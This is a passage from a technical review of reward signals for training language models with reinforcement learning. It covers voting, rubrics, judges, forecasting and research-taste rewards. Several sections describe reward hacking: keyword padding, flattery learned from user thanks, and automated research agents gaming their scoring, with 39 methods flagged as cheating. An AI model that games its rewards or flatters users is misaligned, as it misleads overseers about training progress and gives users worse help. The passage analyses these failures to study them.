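Even random rewards can raise scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that rewarding the Qwen model for matching an incorrect majority answer also raised its accuracy, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or declined.

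A random score has no connection to the response, and ∇log π(y) averages to zero over everything the model might write. Random rewards should therefore cancel out. *Checking the Checkers* lists three explanations for why they don't:

- **Clipping.** Under GRPO's usual limit of 1.28 times the old probability, a token at 0.9 can never reach the ceiling, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.0128 in one update. Random updates may therefore strengthen existing habits, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.
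- **Contamination.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **Model strength.** The clipping effect may be too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family gain from random rewards too.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that random rewards with clipping mainly change how widely the model spreads its choices. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasises the starting model more. If the prompt already elicits useful behaviour some of the time, a random update will sometimes reinforce it. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so they don't settle which explanation is right. A gain by a Qwen model on an old mathematics benchmark is weak evidence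 about a new reward method unless random rewards produce a smaller gain.

### The model's own probability of the reference

Many questions have a reference answer in free-form prose, which rules grade badly. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use such references without any separate grader. They compute the reward in four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program removes the answer and inserts the reference in its place.
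3. The model reads the combined text, and the program averages the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of the reference.
4. The program subtracts the average that the same reference gets with no reasoning in front of it, and raises any negative result to zero.

Subtracting a reference's score without reasoning from its score after reasoning corrects for references that are easy to guess. If a reference scores 0.6 without reasoning and 0.9 after it, the reward is 0.3.

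Yu and colleagues used the probability reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics. The model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 40.9% to 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for training with a rule-based verifier. The gap was wider for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which rose from 35.6% to 42.3% with the probability reward and to 38.5% with the verifier. The Llama result is better evidence that the reward carries real information, because Llama models gained little from random rewards.

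The reward depends heavily on how the token probabilities are combined. Suppose a three-token reference gets probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one rollout and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products differ by a factor of five, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55. One unexpected synonym can therefore dominate a product, and rewards computed as products scored about 22 points lower on two benchmarks. The mean, however, can give too little weight to a decisive token. If one token in a ten-token reference separates "rises" from "falls", a rollout that makes the wrong word far more likely can still score 0.86, with 0.01 on that token and 0.95 on each of the other nine. Small differences in phrasing could then affect the reward more than whether the answer is right.

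A graded reward like this could in principle help with hard queries, since eight wrong rollouts would still get eight different scores. But Yu and colleagues discard queries whose scores vary little within the group, including those on which every rollout scores low. Removing this filter lowered results by 1.4 and 2.9 points on the two benchmarks they checked. The trial therefore supports using probability rewards to replace a grader, but it doesn't show that they help a model reach solutions it almost never finds.

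### References broken into checkable parts

A reference answer to a request such as "explain how inflation affects mortgages" may run to several paragraphs, and a good response need not resemble it closely. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns each reference into a set of small checks that a program can run. A language model lists the reference's key points and picks a few keywords for each. These keywords make up about 15% of the reference text. The model also writes short programs that check style, such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of a content score and a style score.

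The content score depends on keyword order and repetition. For each key point, the program finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in the reference and the response, then divides its length by the length of the longer keyword list. Suppose the reference has "inflation", "interest rates" and "mortgages". A response that swaps the first two keywords scores 2/3. A response that repeats the whole list three times has nine keywords, of which three match, so it scores 1/3.

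The table gives average scores over five benchmarks of open-ended requests. Each reinforcement learning run used 10,000 prompts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Imitation of 10,000 references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Imitation of 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Probability of the reference (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubric graded by GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 | 37.2 |
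| Reward model trained on preferences | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Random rewards produced almost no gain here, so the gains from the other rewards depend on what those rewards measure. The probability reward had beaten a rule-based verifier on short answers, but it did slightly worse than the rubric and the preference reward model when the reference answers were long.

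The method failed when Jiang and colleagues replaced the ordered comparison with a plain count of keywords. The 3B model learned to write extremely long responses with as many keywords as possible, and its average fell to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no content score. The ordered version prevents this, but it can't check what a response claims, because sentences like "inflation raises interest rates" and "inflation lowers interest rates" contain the same keywords.

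Language models also graded responses on some of the benchmarks, and GPT-4o-mini wrote both the references and the checks, so part of the advantage could come from a style that such graders score highly. That cannot be the whole explanation, because on IFEval, where programs check whether a response follows instructions, the 3B model scored 37.7% with the keyword method and 32.8% with the preference reward model.

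References can also serve as a pool of examples instead of as answers to match. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a judge learns to estimate the probability that an answer came from the references and not from the model, and this probability is the only reward. The judge has to keep training alongside the model. The method matched or beat verifiable rewards on arithmetic, code and chemistry. Human experts also mistook its grant application abstracts for real ones more often than they did those of strong frontier models, though an abstract can pass for real without proposing good research.

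### Majority votes and the model's own confidence

A developer who has no reference answers can derive them from the model's own answers. TTRL (Zuo et al., 2025) samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as the reference, and rewards every rollout whose answer matches it.

Yu and colleagues' comparison included a Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way. It averaged 50.4%, against 40.9% for the untrained model and 52.6% for the model trained with rules and references. Its 82.1% on MATH-500 was the highest score in the comparison. However, it had trained on the MATH-500 questions, without their answers, and random rewards also produce large gains with this kind of model and benchmark. The model scored 15.8% on the 2024 AIME, up from 6.5% before training but below the 17.7% achieved by training with references.

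A majority vote can be more accurate than a reference answer. On the sail problem, it would choose 12.7, which is closer to the truth than the dataset's 12.8. But voting works only if the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time. A majority vote over nine samples is then right 73% of the time, and a vote over 65 samples about 95% of the time. If the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, those figures fall to 27% and 5%. More samples make the vote more likely to pick the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct.

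A vote can choose the correct answer without an absolute majority. In the group of eight rollouts for the milk problem, only three ended at 616, but that was still the most common answer. If only one had ended at 616, three at 700, and the remaining four at four other answers, the vote would have chosen 700. Each rollout that ended at 700 would then get an advantage of +1.29, and the one correct rollout would get −0.77. With an accurate grader, the correct rollout would get +2.65.

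Voting therefore fails on the same hard queries as ordinary sampling, and it does more damage there. When every rollout in a group is wrong, an accurate grader leaves the model unchanged, but voting still rewards the most common mistake. The model then becomes more likely to repeat that mistake and even less likely to find the solution.

The same reasoning suggests a limit on accuracy. If the most common answer is right on 70% of questions, and practice on one question doesn't affect the others, training pushes accuracy towards 100% on those questions and towards zero on the rest. A model that began at 55% could reach 70% but would then stop improving, because its answers to each question would all agree. Transfer between questions could raise or lower this limit. It could also lead to collapse, since answering "0" to every question would produce perfect agreement.

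Rewards for confidence have much the same problem. They train the model to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens, without checking whether those tokens lead to a correct answer. Yu and colleagues note that this has improved reasoning only in certain model families and reduces the variety of responses, which makes rare solutions harder to find. In the one-example trial, encouraging more varied tokens also raised accuracy. Since opposite objectives can both raise scores, it is doubtful that either gives the model information about which answers are correct.

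Voting also requires answers that can match. Two good essays are never identical, so there is no most common essay to reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that the evidence for majority-vote rewards comes from benchmarks with short answers that a program can extract, and that this evidence does not show that the rewards work on tasks with several separate requirements.

### Written rubrics

A rubric replaces the reference with a list of criteria. For a harmful request, the rubric might require the response to refuse, explain the risk, cite the relevant rule and offer a safer alternative. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) argues that open-ended tasks need separate marks because a single overall score can't distinguish between different failures, for example an incomplete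 response and a complete but badly presented one.

Partial credit also helps when full success is rare. If a model meets each of four criteria 30% of the time, independently, it meets all four in 0.8% of attempts. With an all-or-nothing reward, only 6% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, but with partial credit, almost every group contains attempts with different scores, which the model can learn from. Test cases provided partial credit in the factory puzzles of Sun and colleagues. The hardest of these puzzles also show the limit of partial credit, because a model can earn the easy points and never earn the difficult ones.

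Jiang and colleagues tested rubrics using a method that Gunjal and colleagues introduced in 2025. The rubrics did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences and worse than the keyword checks, but this was one implementation with a small grader. A later comparison in creative writing suggests that a stronger grader helps, though it cannot supply a criterion missing from the rubric.

A rubric can also reward a response that meets each criterion only superficially. The keyword count is an extreme example. Its only criteria were whether each term appeared, and the model met them by padding. A language model grading against a rubric should catch such crude padding, but it may still accept a "safer alternative" that is useless in practice. Whether a model learns to exploit such a flaw depends partly on the model. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking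 even after researchers had primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A rubric that works with one model may therefore fail with another.

### A stronger model as judge

Judges without reference answers have to work out whether a response is right. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* tests how well this works on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are too complicated for rules to check. The trained model was Qwen3-1.7B, and the judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. The table gives the trained model's average accuracy on five mathematics contests.

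| Source of the reward | References | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.2% |
| Rule-based verifier | Yes | 35.7% |
| Best of three preference reward models | No | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the same model | No | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained as a judge | No | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | No | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | No | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | Yes | 43.2% |

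With the best judge, removing the references made no measurable difference. This is surprising because a reference made the untrained 32B judge 16 points more accurate at telling correct responses from wrong ones. A judge without a reference may benefit from examining the whole chain of thought. The comparison may also be too noisy to show a small loss, since the run without references did better on one of the two Harvard–MIT contests and worse on the other.

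The trained judge still relied on outside supervision, because it learned from 18,774 of the small model's responses that GPT-OSS-120B had labelled correct or incorrect. The source of the responses also mattered. When the 32B judge trained on answers by a Llama model or by the larger Qwen3-8B, it became more accurate on similar answers, but the policy it then graded reached only 41.1% and 40.4% respectively, slightly below the result with the untrained judge. A judge's score on a fixed test therefore poorly predicts how it will perform in training, as the audits of graders with references also showed.

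The method depends most on the judge being stronger than the model it grades. Qwen3-1.7B gained 3.6 points by judging its own answers, less than half the gain with the best 32B judge, and training it as a judge made the result slightly worse. A developer with a small model can use a larger one as the judge, but the developer of the strongest model doesn't have that option. The judge's verdicts are also least reliable on queries it could not solve.

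When answers can't be marked simply right or wrong, the judge can compare rollouts in pairs. Eight rollouts make 28 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders to cancel any position bias takes 56 verdicts. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with itself as the judge, its win rate on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard rose from 6.9% to 14.7%. Training with one preference reward model instead gave 15.8% on the same test, but it lowered the win rate on hard technical prompts, which self-judging raised.

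### Tasks rebuilt around a hidden answer

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, change the task so that it has a correct answer. Their method, SpyRL, borrows from a party game in which one player has different information and the others try to find out who it is. To train a model to write summaries, it works as follows:

1. Five copies of the model each receive a government report. One of them, the spy, gets a version with 20% of the text masked.
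2. Each copy writes a summary.
3. Each copy reads all five summaries and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote.
4. A vote for the spy earns a reward of 1, and any other vote earns 0. A separate reward for the summaries falls as a player attracts more votes.

The program chose the spy, so it can check every vote exactly without anyone having to define a good summary. The summary rewards always add to zero. Suppose the spy gets three votes, one ordinary player gets two, and the other three get none. With both weights in the reward formula set to 1, the spy gets −2.5, the suspected player gets −0.875, and each of the others gets +1.125. An ordinary player therefore gains by writing a summary that could only have come from the full report.

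Only the votes are checked exactly. The reward for a summary depends on what the voters think of it, so it works only if voters are more suspicious of worse summaries. Wang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o rank the outputs from 100 games each of summarising and story writing, and outputs with more votes ranked lower. Ten doctoral students also compared stories for 400 prompts. They preferred the trained 4B model's stories to those of its starting version 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on the other.

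SpyRL's results against models trained with rubrics depended on which model had marked the rubrics. When GPT-4o compared the stories, it chose SpyRL's 59% and 56% of the time if a 27B model had marked the rubrics, but only 49% and 48% if GPT-4o had marked them. The hidden-answer game thus matched rubric training with a strong grader and saved about $900 in grading costs. However, the rubric runs lasted only 50 iterations, compared with 100 for SpyRL, and GPT-4o may favour a model that it helped to train.

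The gains in mathematics are harder to accept. SpyRL raised Qwen3-4B's score on the 2024 AIME from 10.3% to 13.3%, but *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports 22.8% for the untrained model. The same problem affects the gain on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, where SpyRL raised the score from 26.3% to 41.3% and the other paper reports 41.9% without training. The two evaluations used different settings, and tight limits on response length in Wang and colleagues' experiments may have lowered the starting model's scores. If so, much of the gain could come from learning to answer within the limit.

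The method also broke down in several tests. When the voters stopped learning, they could no longer tell good responses from better ones, and MATH500 accuracy levelled off near 72% instead of reaching 79.5%. Without a correction for the spy's disadvantage, training penalised the model for lacking information, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 61.9%. A model trained on the mathematical version of the game wrote worse stories than before, losing about 59% of comparisons with its starting version. Wang and colleagues also cite studies in which long self-play ended in degeneration or collapse, though their alternating schedule is meant to prevent this.

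For hard tasks, the main weakness is that every reward is relative. If all five summaries are poor, the least suspicious one still earns a positive reward. The game can move a model from mediocre to good work when some of its attempts are better than others, but it can't detect when all of them have failed. The task must also involve information that makes the work visibly worse when it is missing. For a summary, part of the report can be masked, but it is less obvious what to hide when the task is to devise a new argument.

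### Proof checkers

A proof checker doesn't require a reference answer or a model's judgment. The developer writes a mathematical claim in a formal language such as Lean, the model writes a proof in the same language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Many different proofs can pass, and nobody may have proved the claim before. The AlphaProof system (Hubert et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning with this kind of check on olympiad problems.

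The developer must instead supply a correct formal statement. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers is therefore false in Lean, although it looks correct, and a model training on it could never earn a reward. It is worse if a statement's assumptions contradict each other, because anything then follows from them, and the checker will correctly accept a short proof unrelated to the intended problem.

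A question that asks for a value needs an extra step. To grade the milk problem this way, someone would have to express the cows, the gallons and the price as formal definitions, and the model would have to propose 616 and prove that this number satisfies the definitions. This is easy for arithmetic and often possible for mathematics and software, but nobody knows how to formally define a good summary.

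Proof checking also doesn't solve the problem of rare success. The checker rejects a proof with one faulty step in a hundred just as it rejects nonsense, so a model that never completes a valid proof gets only groups of attempts that are all wrong. Unlike a vote or a lenient judge, the checker never rewards the most common mistake, so these groups do no harm.

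## Tasks whose signal is implicit

In tasks whose signal is implicit, nobody can state the right answer, and the evidence of success comes late, covers only part of the task or is hard to separate from later events. Developers therefore can't rely on rubrics and judges, as they can when they lack reference answers for summaries, which a reader can usually tell are good or bad within minutes. One example is choosing a scientific research direction. Another is helping someone through a career change over several months, where the adviser learns only whether the person comes back and how things turn out. Judging whether an AI safety proposal is sound also belongs here, because some of the dangers it addresses come from systems that nobody has built yet.

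### A research question in the training loop

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a test of research judgment from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. It includes a realistic query about what research would help a company whose model resists prompt injection in benchmarks but fails against new kinds of attack once it is in use. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

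Suppose the model writes a group of eight proposals. The grader has no reference answer, so the most direct way to score them is to carry them out. The fellowship projects behind the test each take one or two researchers four months, with up to $15,000 of computing per month, so grading this one group could take 64 person-months and $480,000 of computing. A training step with 512 rollouts, like DeepSeek's, could cost $31 million in computing. At four months per step, DeepSeek's 10,400 steps would take nearly 3,500 years.

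In practice a team would carry out only one of the eight proposals, so nobody would know how the other seven would have turned out. The update needs all eight scores because it compares each one with the group's average. The team can't try the others later in the same situation, because by then it has learned from the first project and attackers have changed tactics. If the model kept training in the meantime, the result would also come from an outdated version's proposal.

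That one result depends on luck and the team's skill as well as on the proposal. Suppose a sound proposal leads to a useful finding 60% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time. The difference in average reward is then 0.2, compared with 1 under an exact grader. Even if half of the proposals were sound, a developer would need about 25 times as many results to see the difference as clearly as with an exact grader.

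Good proposals may also be rare. The model has to pick the right weakness, turn it into a question an experiment can answer, and identify what could make the answer misleading. As in any long task, one wrong decision can spoil the result, even if the model usually gets each one right.

### How grading errors and rare success combine

A developer who can't wait for results will use a quicker and less accurate grader. Suppose it accepts 90% of good rollouts and 5% of bad ones. If the success rate is p, the share of accepted rollouts that are good is

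0.90p / (0.90p + 0.05(1 − p))

At p = 0.5, 95% of the rewarded rollouts are good. At p = 0.01, 10,000 rollouts contain 100 good ones and 9,900 bad ones. The grader passes 90 of the good ones and 495 of the bad ones, so only 15% of the rewarded rollouts are good. About 38% of groups of eight contain an accepted rollout, and in roughly four-fifths of those groups, every accepted rollout is bad. Nearly all of the groups with only bad accepted rollouts would produce no update under an exact grader.

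The damage depends on which bad rollouts pass. If the grader's errors are unrelated to content, the average score is 0.05 + 0.85p, with gradient 0.85 × ∇p. The average update then points in the same direction as with an exact grader but is 15% smaller. The bad rollouts that pass don't differ systematically from those that fail, so their effects cancel out over many samples.

The number of samples needed grows quickly as success becomes rarer. The table shows how many rollouts a developer needs, relative to an exact grader at p = 0.5, to estimate the update direction equally well. The calculation assumes a plain policy gradient in which good and bad rollouts contribute terms of similar size.

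| Success rate p | Accepted rollouts that are good | Rollouts needed, exact grader | Rollouts needed, 90%/5% grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 25 | 190 |
| 0.001 | 1.8% | 250 | 17,000 |

When the success rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, an exact grader needs ten times as many rollouts, but the imperfect one needs almost 90 times as many. The method's two limits therefore compound each other. A grader that is adequate for queries of medium difficulty can need too many rollouts to be practical on hard ones, even though its errors are random.

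Errors are worse when they are tied to a feature that the model can produce. Suppose a model advises users on their plans and is rewarded based on their follow-up behaviour, such as thanking it. Users thank it for good advice 90% of the time. They thank it for bad advice 41% of the time if the advice praises their plan and 1% of the time if it doesn't. If a tenth of the bad advice contains praise, users still thank the model for bad advice 5% of the time overall, as before.

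At a success rate of 1%, the model's average reward is 5.9%. Doubling the success rate would raise it to 6.7%, while doubling the share of bad advice that contains praise would raise it to 9.8%. If the two changes are otherwise equally easy to learn, the gradient update pushes the model about four times as hard towards praise as towards good advice. At a success rate of 50%, it pushes about twelve times as hard towards good advice. The same user reactions would therefore train a capable model to give good advice but a weak one to flatter.

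Collecting reactions from more users averages out random variation, but their preference for praise remains. Some follow-up behaviour is also ambiguous, since a person who never returns may have solved the problem or given up on the adviser.

### Forecasting past events

Forecasting shows that late and noisy outcomes can train a model. Nobody ever learns the correct probability of an election result, but the election does eventually have a winner. If the model gives a probability q and the outcome y is 1 or 0, the reward can be

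reward = −(q − y)²

The squared error, averaged over questions, is called the Brier score. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14B model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The prompts included news headlines published before the forecast date. A larger run added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model trained on each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led it to memorize the outcomes.

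Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. About 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the 39% fell to 8%. A group of two forecasts shows the cause. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the forecasts are 0.90 and 0.99. The forecast of 0.90 is better on average, with an expected Brier score of 0.090 against 0.098 (lower is better), because 0.99 scores much worse when the event does not happen. But dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 to whichever forecast scores better on the actual outcome and −1 to the other, however large the difference. The forecast of 0.99 therefore gets +1 nine times out of ten and −1 the tenth time, so training favours it. *AlphaBet* (2026), a later forecasting paper, makes the general point that a scoring rule designed to reward honest probabilities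 can lose that property when its scores are converted into a training update.

The table gives results on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
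| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model closed about 40% of the gap between its starting version and the market. Some of this improvement may come from combining seven forecasts, since a model trained on only the first 10,000 questions scored 0.199 without combining forecasts.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain from less data. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 events with four forecasts each, using a logarithmic score and no division by the standard deviation. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score fell from 0.247, barely better than answering 50% every time, to 0.179. A model seven times as large scored 0.211 without this training. Calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. If that error was similar at every level of confidence, better calibration accounts for roughly half of the improvement,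 and the rest comes from better judgment of which events were likely.

Both teams trained on events that had already happened and hid later news from the model, so they didn't have to wait for outcomes. This works because a forecast doesn't influence the event, so one outcome can grade every rollout in the group. Forecasts also get partial credit, so four different probabilities get four different scores, and a group is hardly ever all wrong. A research proposal has neither advantage, since it has an outcome only if someone carries it out.

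The events in *Future-as-Label* also resolved within days or weeks. Turtel and colleagues used a language model with access to later news to determine what had happened, and discarded events it could not settle with high confidence. The data therefore lack the ambiguous outcomes that are common in long projects.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) added steps before the forecast by making the model search the web and read pages to find its own evidence. Filters blocked anything published after the cutoff. Training on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions improved the model's calibration by 30–40% and reduced its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout, so the reward affected how the model gathered evidence as well as its final forecast. The trained model scored 0.254, beating four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5. If the measure works as in the first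 Polymarket trial, that score is slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, so beating those models is not strong evidence of skill.

### Citations as a reward

Research ideas have no resolution date, but other scientists' reactions leave a record. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use that record in three steps:

1. They pair up papers, each represented by its title and abstract, and label the one with more citations relative to the other as the better idea.
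2. They train a judge to predict these labels.
3. They use the judge as the reward model for a second model that proposes research ideas.

*TastyBench* ranks papers by how fast they gain citations, measured as the slope of a straight line fitted to each paper's citation count over time. This ranking requires no expert ratings.

Citations give developers years of real reactions that they could not practically collect otherwise, but they also depend on field size, fashion and how well known the authors are. The judge used as a reward reads only titles and abstracts, so an idea that would fail in the laboratory can receive as high a reward as one that would work, provided the two read equally well. Nothing later in the loop corrects the mistake. Training could therefore make ideas sound more promising much faster than it makes them more likely to succeed.

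Comparing proposals with what researchers went on to publish is a more exact check. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. The models matched the research communities in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches. A developer could use this comparison as a reward, much like a forecasting question. It would teach a model to predict what a community will do next, which is useful but different from good judgment, because a valuable idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would receive no reward.

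### Expert opinion on safety proposals

Experts can give a verdict within minutes, but they often disagree. To build *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues had a language model write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion. Keeping only pairs with a score gap of at least two points, and limiting how often any one proposal could appear, left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

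The discussions show that a better procedure could resolve only some of the disagreements. Misreading the proposal caused 17% of them, and more time would presumably fix most of those. Only further research can settle the 23% that came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and no experiment would settle those.

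The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, and every other model's score was within the range of chance. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Baig and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

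A judge that is right 60% of the time could still train a model if its errors were random, though training would need about 25 times as many comparisons as with a perfect judge. The errors in *TASTE* were not random. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with the overall figure, this implies that Fable 5 was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but same-question pairs are the relevant ones for this kind of training, because a group consists of rollouts for the same query.

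On these pairs, the judge models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A model can easily learn to answer a question directly, so rewards from such a judge would probably have the same effect as praise in the advice example, and teach the model to write on-topic proposals instead of sound ones.

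One commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objects that the comparison was unfair to both sides, since the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal and the model used few tokens and could not search the web. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which gives the objection some support. The objection also applies to the labels, because the test measures agreement with experts' quick judgments, and a model that found a real flaw they had missed would lose points.

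### Safety research with a measurable score

The same field also has problems with a measurable score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten kinds of unwanted behaviour that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models for about 30 minutes at a time and saw the resulting scores. The scores guided the agents much as a reward guides training, but this was search rather than reinforcement learning because the agents' own parameters never changed.

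Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers contributed ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

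The comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. The difference in feedback is also the most likely reason the results differ so much from those in *TASTE*, since an agent that can test an idea in half an hour does not need good judgment about it beforehand.

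*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a second test of research skill, gives a similar result. Models designed experiments for eight fixed research problems with measurable results, and another agent carried out the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the compute of the best human expert to reach the same score. A different model did best on *TASTE*, which also tests a different skill, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of having a score.

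Chen and colleagues also chose their problems so that both of the method's conditions held. They used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 5% and 90% on it, since a score near zero might mean that the model lacked the ability. They used three to five benchmarks for each behaviour because they found that improving the score on a single benchmark did not produce a general result.

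The chosen methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general abilities missed these drops because, with 200 test questions, it reliably detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Some agents also exploited the scoring. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, 26 of which reran the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

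*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar problems in three case studies at Arcadia Impact. The metrics often missed the purpose of the task, and researchers formed wrong impressions from reading the agents' long logs. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can delegate problems with a verifiable number but must still decide which numbers are worth raising, which is itself a task with an implicit signal.

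Errors in that kind of judgment can also add up. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, consider a programme in which many automated studies feed into one estimate of whether a new system is safe. Suppose each of ten studies has a 20% chance of overlooking a danger. All ten will overlook it about once in ten million times if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they share the same blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be correlated, because the agents share parameters and training data and the studies share assumptions. The estimate could then be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive.

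### Whether "fails" is the right word

Training on implicit signals can work. The forecasting trials improved on their starting models using outcomes that were noisy and had originally arrived late. Human preferences, which are also hard to write down, worked well as a signal for chat requests in the experiments of Yin and colleagues, and the reward model's advantage over verifiers remained after a correction for length and formatting. Raters can recognise a good reply to these requests, and the model could already write some good replies.

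"Learns slowly and towards a proxy" fits the harder tasks better, and the advice example suggests that the model learns the proxy first. At a success rate of 1%, training first adds praise to the bad advice, because that is the quickest way to earn reward. Once all the bad advice contains praise, training favours better advice again, because good advice still earns thanks more often (90% of the time against 41%). But the difference has shrunk and the noise has grown, so the developer would need about 100 times as many rollouts as with an exact grader, compared with about eight times if the errors had been random. Meanwhile, the average reward would have risen from 6% to 41% with no improvement in the advice, and a developer who watched only the reward would think that training had gone well.

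If users thank a model as often for bad advice accompanied by praise as for good advice, training on their thanks won't favour better advice, however many users respond. Current models' judgments of competing research proposals may provide a similarly uninformative signal, or even a misleading one. On the 18 same-question pairs in *TASTE*, the best model of August 2026 preferred the proposal that experts had rated lower more often than the one they had rated higher.

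## What frontier systems show

The largest models have trained far longer and on many more tasks than any model in the experiments above, so their results are the best evidence of what the method can achieve. It is hard to learn from them why the method works, because developers publish test scores more freely than training methods, and a high score may be due as much to the starting model, long computation on each question or human help as to reinforcement learning.

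### Rules and reward models in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's first reasoning model is the best-documented large system. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version without an imitation stage, using only rule-based rewards. A program compared mathematical answers with references and ran code against test cases, and another rule rewarded the model for separating its chain of thought from its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company didn't use a trained reward model on reasoning tasks because the policy tends to find ways to exploit one during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes a lot of computing and complicates the process.

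R1-Zero reasoned well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
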